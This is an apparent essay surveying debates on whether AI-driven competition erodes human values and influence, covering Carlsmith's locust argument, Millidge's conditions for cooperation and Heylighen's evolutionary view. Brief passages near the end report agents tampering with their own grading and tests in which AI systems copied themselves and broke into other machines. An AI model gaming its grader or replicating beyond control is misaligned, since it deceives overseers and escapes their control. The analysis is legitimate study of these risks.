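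Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, which resemble Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted. People might stay rich while their share of the economy shrinks, which the researchers, like Bostrom, still regard as an enormous loss. Or AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford basic necessities. Valuable life as a whole would not necessarily decline, because the AI systems that took over might be conscious and live well.

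*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts like this one assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness, because mass unemployment or a political revolt could halt the construction of data centres long before people had lost their influence. But the revolt would have to come while the government still needed people who could refuse its orders.

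### Would rival states protect their citizens?

Two speakers at a workshop on civilisation after AGI, held on 14 July 2025, disagreed about where competition between states leads. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes both talks. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented joint work with Dafoe and used historical examples to argue that technological competition can sometimes push states to reduce protections for their own citizens.

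Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, recorded the steps of MacInnes's argument. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies, so competition selects among institutions. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that treat people worse, those institutions will spread, however harmless the technology seemed. According to MacInnes, this holds only if competition is "sufficiently competitive". Schaeffer was not persuaded, and wondered whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

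The condition risks making the argument circular. If competition counts as sufficient only when it makes people worse off, the conclusion is true by definition. The claim needs a separate measure of competition, such as how often weaker states lose territory or collapse.

Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, then used evolutionary game theory to argue that if only two states are competing, there is an equilibrium in which citizens keep their welfare. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls his argument a direct rebuttal of MacInnes, but they could both be right. The same game may also have bad equilibria, so the states won't necessarily reach the good one.

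The number of competing states could matter because each additional state raises the chance that at least one is willing to sacrifice its citizens' welfare for power, and one may be enough to put pressure on all the rest. If each state has a 5% chance of being willing, whatever the others do, there is about a 90% chance that neither of two states is willing, but only about a 36% chance that none of 20 is. The United States and China lead in AI today, so the two-state case is plausible, but it would become less realistic if more countries, or companies as powerful as countries, joined the race.

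David Duvenaud, who helped organise the workshop and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path to a future in which human interests are respected. The *Summary* described the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the call for a third workshop in May 2026, still included the question of how political systems could adapt to a world in which humans are no longer necessary.

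### What experts expect by 2030

AI experts already regard competition as one of AI's most serious risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study defined "competitive dynamics" as a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

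The experts gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, which tied for the highest of 24 risks with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and about a 7% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

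| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single large hurricane can cause losses that large. These figures therefore do not estimate the chance that competition will destroy everything worth having. The scale also did not directly include harm to animals or AI systems. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

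The experts seem to think that precautions would help more against reckless races than against the concentration of power, and the concentration of power is closer to what worries Kulveit and colleagues. But the study left the precautions vague, so the experts may have imagined very different policies. Its definition of competitive dynamics also covers only the release of unsafe products, which leaves out the possibility that governments could stop needing their citizens even if companies sold only safe and reliable AI.

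## Are good values at a disadvantage in themselves? (2025)

Even if every AI system were safe, reliable and loyal to its owner, civilisation might still head towards outcomes nobody wants. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that these would probably look like "growth for growth's sake". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy who has since joined Anthropic, tried to explain how this could happen in his talk "Can Goodness Compete?". *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* lists it as the first keynote at the July 2025 workshop. Carlsmith thought people had treated several different problems as one, though some were much easier than others, and he wanted to find the hardest.

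### Who does the work, and for whom

Carlsmith first argued that humans can't compete as workers in the long run. Once machines can do everything, a biological human will be the best choice for almost no job. He said that people who hope customers will always want human priests and poets are assuming that the customers will be human and still have money. He was slightly less sure by that November, when he said in Forethought's interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)* that, after talking to an economist, he could see how existing people might still be worth employing, even if nobody would pay to create them. He still expected human labour's share of income to fall.

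People who lose their jobs don't necessarily lose their influence. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things people value. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard provides the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Today the three often go together, because most people work to support themselves and their families, but an automated economy could separate them. A person's superhuman AI might earn money and fight off attackers as effectively as any rival's, then hand over the proceeds for the person to enjoy.

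Carlsmith found this picture alien and wasn't sure that values can be separated so neatly from the ability to pursue them. The argument also depends on who owns what, since parents can hire a guard only if they can pay. Kulveit and colleagues fear that most people will lose the income that gives them a say in the economy. Human values can therefore stay competitive without human labour only if people keep enough property or political power to direct the machines.

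Good values could also make an AI less competitive in two ways, which Carlsmith calls alignment taxes. First, it may be difficult to give an AI the right goal. Goodness is harder to measure than clicks, so a company that only wants clicks may finish its AI sooner. Better engineering could remove that disadvantage. Second, the values themselves rule out some ways of competing. An AI that has perfectly learned never to lie can't win a contract by lying. Carlsmith concentrated on this second kind of disadvantage because it would remain even if engineers completely solved alignment.

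### When an agreement would help

In negative-sum competition, all participants end up worse off than they would under some available agreement. In an arms race, for example, two powers that fear each other build huge arsenals, and neither gains an advantage because the other keeps up. Both would prefer to have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. For that, each needs a way to make promises that the other will believe, which can be very hard, as Fearon showed. But Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because nobody wants the waste, and more advanced civilisations may be better at bargaining and making binding commitments.

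He thinks the problem is harder when one side's values give it an advantage and it has no reason to agree to a change. Suppose settlers could burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would rather keep the galaxy's matter for paperclips, so it would gladly sign a treaty against burning galaxies. Locusts would refuse, because they want to burn resources as fast as possible. They might also love building weapons, in which case nobody could negotiate an end to an arms race with them.

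The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because good agents who copied the burning would destroy what they were racing for. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't separate the two problems clearly enough. The distinction affects how a good agent should behave, because restraint can encourage a rival who also wants to avoid waste to hold back too, but it only leaves more for a locust.

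The earlier game, in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, can show how much the rival's values matter. Replace one player with a locust that spends its whole half-galaxy on the contest whatever the other player does. If the other player spends c, it ends up with

(0.5 − c) + c/(c + 0.5)

This is highest when c is about 0.21.

| Rival | What the good player spends | What the good player ends up with |
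|---|---|---|
| Wants to use the galaxy, with an agreement | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wants to use the galaxy, without an agreement | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Locust, with an agreement that gives it as much of the new galaxy as it would have won | 0 | 0.79 |
| Locust, without an agreement | 0.21 | 0.59 |

In the third row, even a locust might have a reason to agree. If it only cares how much it consumes, it gains nothing by making the other player waste resources. It could take the 71% of the new galaxy that it would have won anyway and let the other player save its 0.21. A locust that cared about the race itself would refuse. Carlsmith's position in the Forethought interview was closer to this second case. He said that "locust" covers many kinds of agent that value things like power or growth for their own sake, and that anyone who wanted to use resources for something else would bargain with them from a weak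 position.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and Carlsmith said he was no expert on the physics. Because of dust and the speed of light, settlers who are already fast may gain little by burning more resources, and Shulman's Eudaimonians could burn only their first galaxies and save the rest. Locusts are therefore most dangerous if burning more resources keeps bringing an advantage until the end, perhaps because it lets them build more probes or warships.

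### Could the same handicaps hurt bad agents?

Carlsmith listed several other ways good values might be a handicap. An audience member asked whether these handicaps might hurt bad agents just as often. Carlsmith admitted that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose the rival from all possible value systems, and it would be surprising if none of them had any advantage over ours. But real competitors will have only some of these value systems, and the most dangerous ones may never appear. He also doubted that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose on land.

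Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, which puts them at a disadvantage whenever they would gain from a betrayal. However, agents with a reputation for honesty can make deals that known liars can't. In Fearon's example, the rising power could have avoided a war if its rival had been able to trust it. Honesty is therefore an advantage if others can check an agent's character before they deal with it. If they can't, a liar can win their trust and then betray them.

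The winning strategy might also be harmful in itself. The most efficient government might exploit its workers or rule as a tyranny, as in MacInnes's argument about institutions that limit welfare. According to Schaeffer, MacInnes listed "bad evolution" alongside bad technology and bad actors as a way AI could lead to a bad future. Carlsmith thinks that about a century of success by liberal societies is far too little evidence about all the political systems that might be possible, though many people expect freedom to keep winning because of it. Bad values could also be at a disadvantage. If joyful workers turn out to be the most productive, a sadistic ruler will have to give up some power to treat them cruelly.

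Some strategies win by putting everyone at risk. The forum debate that produced the galaxy game also included a game that illustrates this. Players A and B each value their own victory at 3 and the destruction of both at 0. A values a victory for B at 2, but B values a victory for A at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise destroys both. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

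B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. Pressing the button is worth 1.8 to A, but surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both players have the same weapon, and A loses only because it is more tolerant. An evil agent could lose in the same way if it preferred life under a rival to a large risk of death.

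People who want to protect biological humans have a weakness that a purely mechanical rival lacks, because humans need air and food and can't be restored from a backup. One participant in the forum debate thought people might have to stay in shelters and avoid outside ideas that could manipulate them, which would take away much of the life they were trying to protect. But bad agents may also have something fragile to defend, such as a dictator's own body.

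An agent that doesn't care whether its values change has an advantage over single-minded machines as well as over good agents. Its advantage over the machines may even be larger, because a machine that only wants paperclips would have to prevent every change to its values, while people like Carlsmith want human values to keep developing.

Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, but it isn't clear that bad ones would have the advantage, since Shulman expected few people to support a plan to fill the universe with locusts. People also often prefer to work with others who share their values. Christiano noted that a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the other way round, so good agents would benefit from it if their values were common and suffer if their values were rare.

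Finally, careless agents may move first. Without stopping to think, they might use a strategy that causes terrible suffering and that they would regret if they reflected on it. A commenter on the talk worried that a race to launch probes would especially disadvantage people who want to reflect before they go. Another writer argued that caring about suffering also slows settlers down, because they have to work out whether their colonies might cause it before they leave, unlike settlers who only want to create as much of something good as possible.

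But haste can lead to worse designs. Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020) explains this with an imaginary animal that needs several mutations to evolve an eye. The first part of the eye is useless by itself and slightly harmful. Under perfect competition, animals with this part die out before any of their descendants can evolve the second. If competition is weaker, a few may survive long enough to evolve a working eye. With a disadvantage of 1% per generation, their numbers relative to their rivals halve about every 69 generations, so the next mutation has to come fairly soon. A society with spare resources could similarly do research that only becomes useful after several steps. This advantage would be smaller against superintelligent locusts, which could also plan several steps ahead.

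Because of these handicaps, good agents can't assume they will compete on equal terms with everyone. But the handicaps don't all favor the same side, so they don't show that goodness loses in general. The outcome depends on which rivals exist and on how easily agents can inspect, threaten or attack each other.

### What a world of locusts might be like

Carlsmith also questioned whether victory for the locusts would be as bad as people assume. He took seriously the common view that competition would wear away everything of value and leave a single efficient design copied everywhere. He also took seriously the view that the result would be worse than nothing because it would contain a great deal of suffering. But he thought both views might underestimate the value of the locust world.

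A successful cosmic locust would have to build excellent spaceships, solve new problems and defeat clever rivals. Carlsmith therefore expects a highly competitive world to contain superintelligent minds that understand the universe extremely well. He told Forethought that they would be "godlike minds", although they might not be conscious. Real locusts are a misleading model for such minds because they eat what is in front of them and don't plan. Cancer cells are also a misleading model, because they kill their host and die with it.

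A member of the audience suggested that a superintelligence could release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but doubted that a blight would cope well with intelligent enemies or unfamiliar problems. His reply depends on enough competition, because a blight that had already consumed everything within reach would have no enemies left to exploit its lack of intelligence.

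He thinks it is an open question whether such minds would be conscious. Any agent that models itself and can examine its own thoughts might be conscious to some degree. If so, locusts would be conscious too. He was less hopeful about other good things:

| What might survive | Why it might | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | It may come from getting what one wants, and locusts would have wants | An agent may be able to pursue goals without enjoying anything |
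| Beauty | Efficient forms can be elegant, like a gazelle | Missiles and factories work well and often aren't beautiful |
| Love and cooperation | Agents gain from working together | They gain little from being kind to the weak |
| Variety | Rivals may keep changing their strategies, as in an ecosystem | One design may win everywhere |

Even if all the locusts were conscious, their lives might still be bad. Carlsmith compared this to nature today, which some people consider a mixture of good and bad and others consider mostly bad. He also pointed out that the locusts would still fight wars.

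Some philosophers think there are moral truths that don't depend on anybody's opinion. Carlsmith told Forethought that a superintelligence might discover such truths and still not behave well, for two reasons. It might know what is right without wanting to do it. And if caring less about morality gave agents even a small advantage, enough selection could remove their motivation to be moral. Similarly, he said, agents with accurate mathematics usually do better, but if a false belief about one part of mathematics made them more powerful, strong selection could produce brilliant minds that held that belief. If competition ended before it had removed the moral motivation, however, the winners might still reflect and choose something good.

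Another common reason for optimism is that competition has already produced us. Carlsmith answered with an analogy in which a small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which is about to create a big fish that will eat the middle one. The middle fish can be glad the process got this far and still want it to stop.

By November he regretted the word "locust", because it makes some agents sound like pests to exterminate. Agents may value growth for its own sake to different degrees, and he wanted any grand bargain to include as many of them as possible. He still thought that unrestrained competition could plausibly be terrible, and that we shouldn't accept it without knowing more.

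### The price of prevention

If no agreement will stop locusts once they are powerful, people would have to prevent them from arising or growing too strong. For example, Carlsmith wrote that a government could ban the creation of minds with locust-like values, or limit space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, new technology or the build-up of weapons. He found these measures frightening, and they reminded him of the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him.

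An audience member suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that this would be much easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous. But people would first have to check all the other ways a rival might gain an advantage. There are also no full locusts today to ban. He expects gradual pressure toward locust-like values, as agents who start by wanting power for some purpose come to want it for itself. Lawmakers would have to decide how much ambition is too much, and some minds might know how to hide theirs.

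Selection also happens at many levels, among ideas and organisations as well as individuals. Some pessimists therefore think that only what Carlsmith called "fractal totalitarianism", the control of competition at every level of society, could stop it. He replied that limiting a few kinds of competition may be enough. Modern economies already do this, since companies may compete on price but not by murdering their rivals' staff. It is much less certain that such limits could hold for millions of years, particularly if people agree on them before technology has stopped improving.

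Even if prevention is possible, the result might not be what people wanted. Attempts to restrain competition could lead to a world tyranny, or to a stagnant and incompetent order that protects itself from criticism. Carlsmith especially fears permanent stasis, because he thinks present-day morality is incoherent and people still have a great deal to learn. Moral learning has come partly from open competition between ideas and ways of life.

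A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let a well-restrained future be worth 1 and unrestrained competition be worth L. If an attempt at prevention either succeeds or ends in a bad order worth T, it is worth making when its chance of success is greater than

(L − T) / (1 − T)

| Value of unrestrained competition (L) | Value of a bad order (T) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
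| 0 | 0 | Any chance above zero |
| 0 | −0.5 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 80% |

The last row fits the commenter who thought that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. Someone with that view should be very reluctant to give a government sweeping powers. Someone who expects locusts to destroy everything could accept a much higher risk of tyranny, unless tyranny would be worse than an empty universe. Disagreements about restraint may therefore come from disagreements about space warfare, or about whether locusts would be conscious and happy.

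Another commenter argued that we would need strong government in space even if defence were easy, because nobody could then invade a distant colony to stop it from creating minds to torture. If attack were easy, the colonies might destroy each other. Rules made before launch might need to forbid only a few terrible things, and could leave colonists free to disagree about the rest.

Despite these dangers, Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned. He wanted a balance between central control and free development, which he conceded was a rather boring answer, and he didn't say where that balance lies.

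### Meeting civilisations that never held back

A civilisation that restrains itself could still meet aliens that haven't. An audience member asked whether this would make the effort pointless. Carlsmith replied that a restrained civilisation would probably lose to fully grown power-maximisers, or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them.

But he doubts that we will meet any. Hanson and others have argued that fast-expanding "grabby" aliens are probably filling the universe. Part of their evidence is that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early in its history. Carlsmith finds this reasoning too elaborate to trust. He prefers a simpler explanation for why we see no sign of aliens: life is extremely rare and the universe is extremely large. There may be nobody else in any region we could ever reach, though he says he could be wrong.

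Seeing no sign of aliens is good evidence that no nearby civilisation began expanding long ago, but weak evidence about distant ones that started more recently. If aliens set out from a billion light-years away at 99% of the speed of light, we would see the first sign of them only about 10 million years before they arrived.

The kind of restraint a civilisation chooses also matters. If it waited a million years to settle its disagreements before expanding, it would lose about a million light-years at the edge of its reach, or about 0.03% of the volume of a region with a radius of 10 billion light-years. If equally fast aliens were expanding towards it, the border between them would be only about half a million light-years closer to home. A permanent ban on expansion or weapons would be far more dangerous, because the aliens could take everything the civilisation had left unclaimed and perhaps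 its home too.

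## Does competition also produce values? (2025–2026)

Carlsmith's case for restraint assumes that competition tends to erode good values. At a later workshop in San Diego in December 2025, which Duvenaud helped organise, Millidge argued that competition had also created many of them. Humans evolved kindness, love and a sense of fairness under harsh Malthusian conditions. He said that any theory implying that such conditions destroy everything of value must be wrong somewhere.

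Millidge mainly argued against Alexander's essay on Moloch, which counted spare resources among the things that protect values. He thinks agents with plenty to spare mostly drift at random. Since most random changes are for the worse, these agents become less fit and pick up strange habits that we wouldn't value either.

### Why one kind of plankton doesn't take over

The ocean contains a huge variety of plankton, even though they live close to the Malthusian limit and compete for the same sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere. Millidge gives four reasons why the most efficient kind hasn't replaced all the others. Getting better at one thing usually has diminishing returns. An organism also has limited energy, so whatever it uses to grow fast it can't use for defence. Specialists can therefore beat it at particular tasks. Each species creates openings for new ones, such as those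 that feed on it.

The last reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage changes with how common it is. When one species spreads, the others gain more from evolving ways to eat it, infect it or avoid it. Suppose a new type has a 10% advantage while it is rare and loses 0.2 percentage points for every percentage point of the population it gains. It spreads quickly at first, but its advantage falls to zero when it makes up half the population and becomes a disadvantage beyond that. In the earlier example, the type that started as one in a million kept its 1% advantage, so it kept spreading. Millidge compares frequency-dependent selection to politics, where weaker powers band together against anyone who is taking over.

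This is a good reason to doubt that competition must end with one design copied everywhere, but a much weaker reason to think the result would be valuable. Millidge grants that plankton presumably have no values, and a universe with a thousand kinds of locust might be no better than one with a single kind. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes experiments in which programs evolve in a computer without human direction. Frequency-dependent selection also appears in these experiments, along with parasites and deception.

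### How rivals learn to cooperate

Millidge thinks kindness exists because a group of cooperators can overpower individuals who fight each other. To stay together, the group has to deter cheats, and he thinks several human emotions evolved to do this. Anger leads people to punish rule-breakers. Envy makes them resist anyone becoming too strong to punish. Affection helps people keep friends who will support them in hard times. Play and curiosity are ways of exploring. Societies later turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty, justice and liberalism.

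Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the underlying problem. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, cheating earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

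Now suppose that after every round there is a probability d of another one. The other player uses a strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did last. The expected totals against it are:

- always cooperate: 3/(1 − d)
- always cheat: 5 + d/(1 − d)
- cheat every other round: 5/(1 − d²)

| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Always cheat | Cheat every other round |
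|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Steady cooperation is the best reply when d is at least two-thirds, meaning the players expect to meet at least three times. But if one of two tit-for-tat players cheats by accident, they take turns punishing each other and each average 2.5 points a round. Millidge therefore recommends a forgiving version, which sometimes cooperates after a betrayal. It does better among players who make mistakes, but a determined cheat can exploit it.

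Cooperation also fails if punishment doesn't hurt the cheater. Suppose one player is so strong that it gets 4 points a round in open conflict by taking what it wants. It then earns more by always cheating than by cooperating, however long the game lasts. Cooperation also fails if players can change their names after every betrayal, because they are then in effect always playing a single round.

The human example is weaker evidence than it seems. Bostrom's point about lucky planets applies, because only creatures that value things would ask where values come from. Millidge adds that cooperation has evolved many times, which is good evidence that competition commonly produces it. Millidge also points out that pets show affection, but this is weaker evidence, since humans, dogs and cats may have inherited their affection from the same early mammals.

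### Six conditions

Millidge lists six conditions under which he thinks competition produces such values, and asks whether a world of many AI systems would meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What could change with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any single agent | One AI might become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides do better by cooperating | An AI that wants only paperclips has little to exchange with one that wants only staplers |
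| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AI systems could remember every betrayal, unless cheats can hide who they are |
| Communication | Agents can make deals | AI systems could share their thoughts directly, or merge |
| Cheating is possible but punishable | Honesty and loyalty have a purpose | AI systems that read each other's minds might make cheating impossible |
| Limited computing power | Agents rely on simple rules such as "don't steal" | An AI might work out each time whether a betrayal would pay |

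Several of these changes would make cooperation easier. Agents that live forever have no last round in which to cheat safely, and agents that can inspect each other's thoughts don't need to guess who is honest. Millidge thinks AI systems might therefore cooperate much better than people do. But if nobody can lie, nobody needs honesty as a virtue. He expects many human values to fade in such a world, though he adds that this may be good.

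The last condition worries him for a different reason. He sees moral rules as shortcuts that people follow because they can't calculate the consequences of every theft. A sufficiently powerful AI could do without them and keep calculating the best moment to betray its partners. It might never find one, and the civilisation would then look peaceful without having anything a philosopher would call values.

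### One mind or many

Millidge's argument needs power to be equal only in the sense that no agent is stronger than all the others combined. He says there is a big gap between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody. If one of ten agents holds 20% of all power and the others split the rest equally, any three of the others can outmatch it, but if it holds 60%, all nine together can't.

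In an essay on whether the future will contain one dominant AI or many, Millidge argues that this depends largely on how quickly AI systems can improve themselves compared with the leader's head start. If every developer's AI doubles its ability in D months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is always

2^(L/D)

times as capable as the runner-up. With a lead of six months, that is only twice as capable if doubling takes six months, but 64 times if it takes one month and about 67 million times if it takes a week. Millidge leaned weakly against the fastest scenario, because training a successor took developers three to six months and research seemed to bring diminishing returns. He allowed that an AI might learn to improve its own skills without training a successor, which would be much quicker.

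He thinks a world of many AI systems would have some advantages for people, who could learn from a badly designed AI and do better with the next. In his view, researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 if they had had only one attempt, but by practising on earlier systems they found methods that worked fairly well. A well-behaved majority could also restrain a few dangerous systems, as societies restrain criminals, unless attack is much easier than defence. But he concedes that AI systems that spend some effort on helping humans might lose ground to those that don't, and that their values could drift as they learn from each other.

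Many minds could also become one by agreement. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because their rulers had to trust generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. Millidge imagines such minds joining into "super-minds", much as single cells once joined to form animals. A super-mind would need defences against something like cancer, in which one part reproduces for its own benefit.

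A super-mind that grew by recruiting would need goals its recruits could accept, so Millidge expects it to want something broader than paperclips. A reader of Millidge's transcript pointed out that recruits might accept very little. If the super-mind wants paperclips and a newcomer with 1% of the bargaining power wants staples, they could form a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both might gain. Such terms depend only on bargaining power, so people with little of it would have little influence on the result.

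Distance would limit how far a super-mind could spread. Light takes more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri, so a colony there would have to make its own decisions. Millidge suggests that a mind might choose not to found such a colony if it expected the colony's values to diverge from its own. Less careful rivals would then settle the stars instead, which is the advantage that critics of the waiting strategy feared.

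### Would the cooperation include us?

Several readers accepted that competition can produce cooperation but doubted that it would be the kind worth having. One distinguished between caring about a friend for the friend's own sake and acting friendly because it is useful. Evolution gave humans the first, which can survive when the friend has nothing left to offer. The reader argued that useful habits are much more fragile. Someone who has walked the same way for decades changes their step as soon as they put on high heels, and an ally whose friendliness is only a habit will drop it soon after it stops being useful. The reader added that revising habits doesn't take enormous computing power, because everyone does it all the time. If that is right, limited computing power protects values less than Millidge thinks.

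Another reader compared cooperating machines to corporations. Corporations have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but nobody cares about a corporation for its own sake, and a world of only corporations would be dead. This closely resembles Bostrom's description of a rich society of mindless modules as uninhabited.

In his reply, Millidge did not claim that competition always produces goodness, only that it can and that it did in human evolution. He thought cooperation might be a common outcome, but conceded that it "doesn't have to involve humans" or lead to values we would consider good.

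One reader raised the most serious difficulty in response. Competition taught humans to cooperate with other humans of similar power, the reader wrote, but their treatment of other species is not encouraging. Millidge's own first condition predicts this. Cattle can't join a coalition, threaten their owners or refuse a deal, so none of the mechanisms he describes protects them. Some people care about animals, which shows that kindness can extend to creatures without power. But it hasn't done so reliably, and humans would need superintelligent agents to extend kindness to them in the same way.

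His talk offers two remedies. One is to connect human brains directly to computers, so that people can keep up with AI systems and take part in their society. This would help people communicate, but it wouldn't give them anything the machines need. The other is to align as many AI systems as possible, even if imperfectly and to somewhat different values, so that they band together against the dangerous ones. This seems more promising, and it also gives competition a smaller role, because the concern for humans would come from the designers and would only have to survive competition.

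### Selected for being useful

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is more reassuring. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that animals seek dominance because their ancestors had to compete for scarce resources, and that AI systems have no such ancestry.

A living thing has to keep feeding and repairing itself, or it dies. Evolution has therefore given it inner signals that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks all our values grew out of signals like this, including the desire for power. A language model produces answers for other people and does nothing to keep itself running. Users and developers keep the models that serve them best, so selection favours usefulness, which he calls the opposite of selfishness. He worries more that chatbots will flatter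 people who hold unhealthy beliefs.

Many researchers reply that an AI needs no inborn drive to want power, because power helps with almost any goal. Heylighen answers that no agent could work out every way to remove every obstacle. Even chess, with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. An intelligent system copes only because it has learned what is relevant. Language models learned this from human writing, and he thinks they absorbed human values along with it. He argues that a model designing a paperclip factory won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

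This argument proves too little, because chess programs beat the best humans while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences. Similarly, an AI would only need to outdo its rivals to be dangerous, not remove every obstacle. Developers also reward what they can measure, which is not the same as usefulness. The OpenAI agents that tampered with their own grading system exploited this difference, even though developers had trained them to be useful.

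Heylighen limits his conclusion to systems that can't reproduce independently. He warns that if selection favoured AI agents that grow and copy themselves, they could compete with us for electricity and evolve values that conflict with ours. He therefore advises against giving them the ability to replicate.

So his reassurance depends on how AI systems get their resources. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), humans will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages grow, even if the systems design their own successors. In this favourable case, an AI has to please people to spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a "breeder" scenario in *Evolvable AI* and contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which nobody controls reproduction.

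*Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a very complex AI only by its behaviour and so may miss rare disasters. For example, if an AI fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of showing no such failure, while a billion tasks in real use would produce roughly a thousand.

Müller and colleagues also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and broke into other machines to do so, which goes further than the OpenAI break-in. They accept that evolution didn't cause this behaviour, but say the behaviour makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry had already argued in Quillette, responding to their original paper, that this scenario is further off than they suggest. The dispute is mainly about timing, since he agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous.

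Such an ecosystem would put AI systems in direct competition with people. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* summarises the argument that both depend on energy, computing power and data, so an AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually take resources that people need to survive. The researchers want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't enforce this until they can measure when a system has become able to evolve.

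In an intermediate case, two AI agents sell equally useful services and pay for their own hardware. Each earns enough to grow by 10% a month, but one hands half its profit to its human owner and so grows by only 5%. After two years, the agent that keeps everything is about three times as large. Customers rewarded usefulness throughout, but selection still favoured the agent that gave people less. Heylighen's argument therefore holds under competition for customers only while people, not the AI systems, decide how the profits are used.

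### When more resources stop helping

Agents would have less reason to fight over resources if having more did them little good. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) uses this idea to predict that advanced AI will be cooperative. He first posted the argument in 2024. He begins with hunter-gatherers. A hunter who has killed a large animal can't eat it all, so he loses little by giving some away. The neighbour who receives it survives and can return the favour when the hunter catches nothing, which happens often. Hadza hunters in Tanzania caught large game on average once in 37 days of hunting during the wet season.

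Under Vallstrom's strict standard for diminishing returns, the benefit must eventually grow more slowly than every root of the resources, including the square root and the cube root. Logarithmic growth meets this standard. When resources rise from a thousand units to a million, their square root grows about 32-fold, but their logarithm only doubles. Studies he cites find that human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income. He therefore expects societies to become more cooperative as they get richer, and points to the long decline in murder and prejudice.

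That evidence is suggestive, but laws and education changed over the same period. Experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money also have mixed results. When the sum is larger, people reject unfair offers less often, but some studies find that proposers offer a smaller share. Vallstrom also suggests that we see no galactic empires because advanced minds have no use for whole galaxies. As with Hanson's model, the rarity of life would explain the empty sky just as well.

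The main problem is that extra resources can keep increasing an agent's fitness after they stop improving its well-being. A hunter can't turn surplus giraffe meat into another hunter, but an upload or AI can turn spare energy into another copy of itself, and the thousandth copy adds as much to its numbers as the first. Agents that stop expanding when they have enough will leave the remaining resources to agents that keep expanding.

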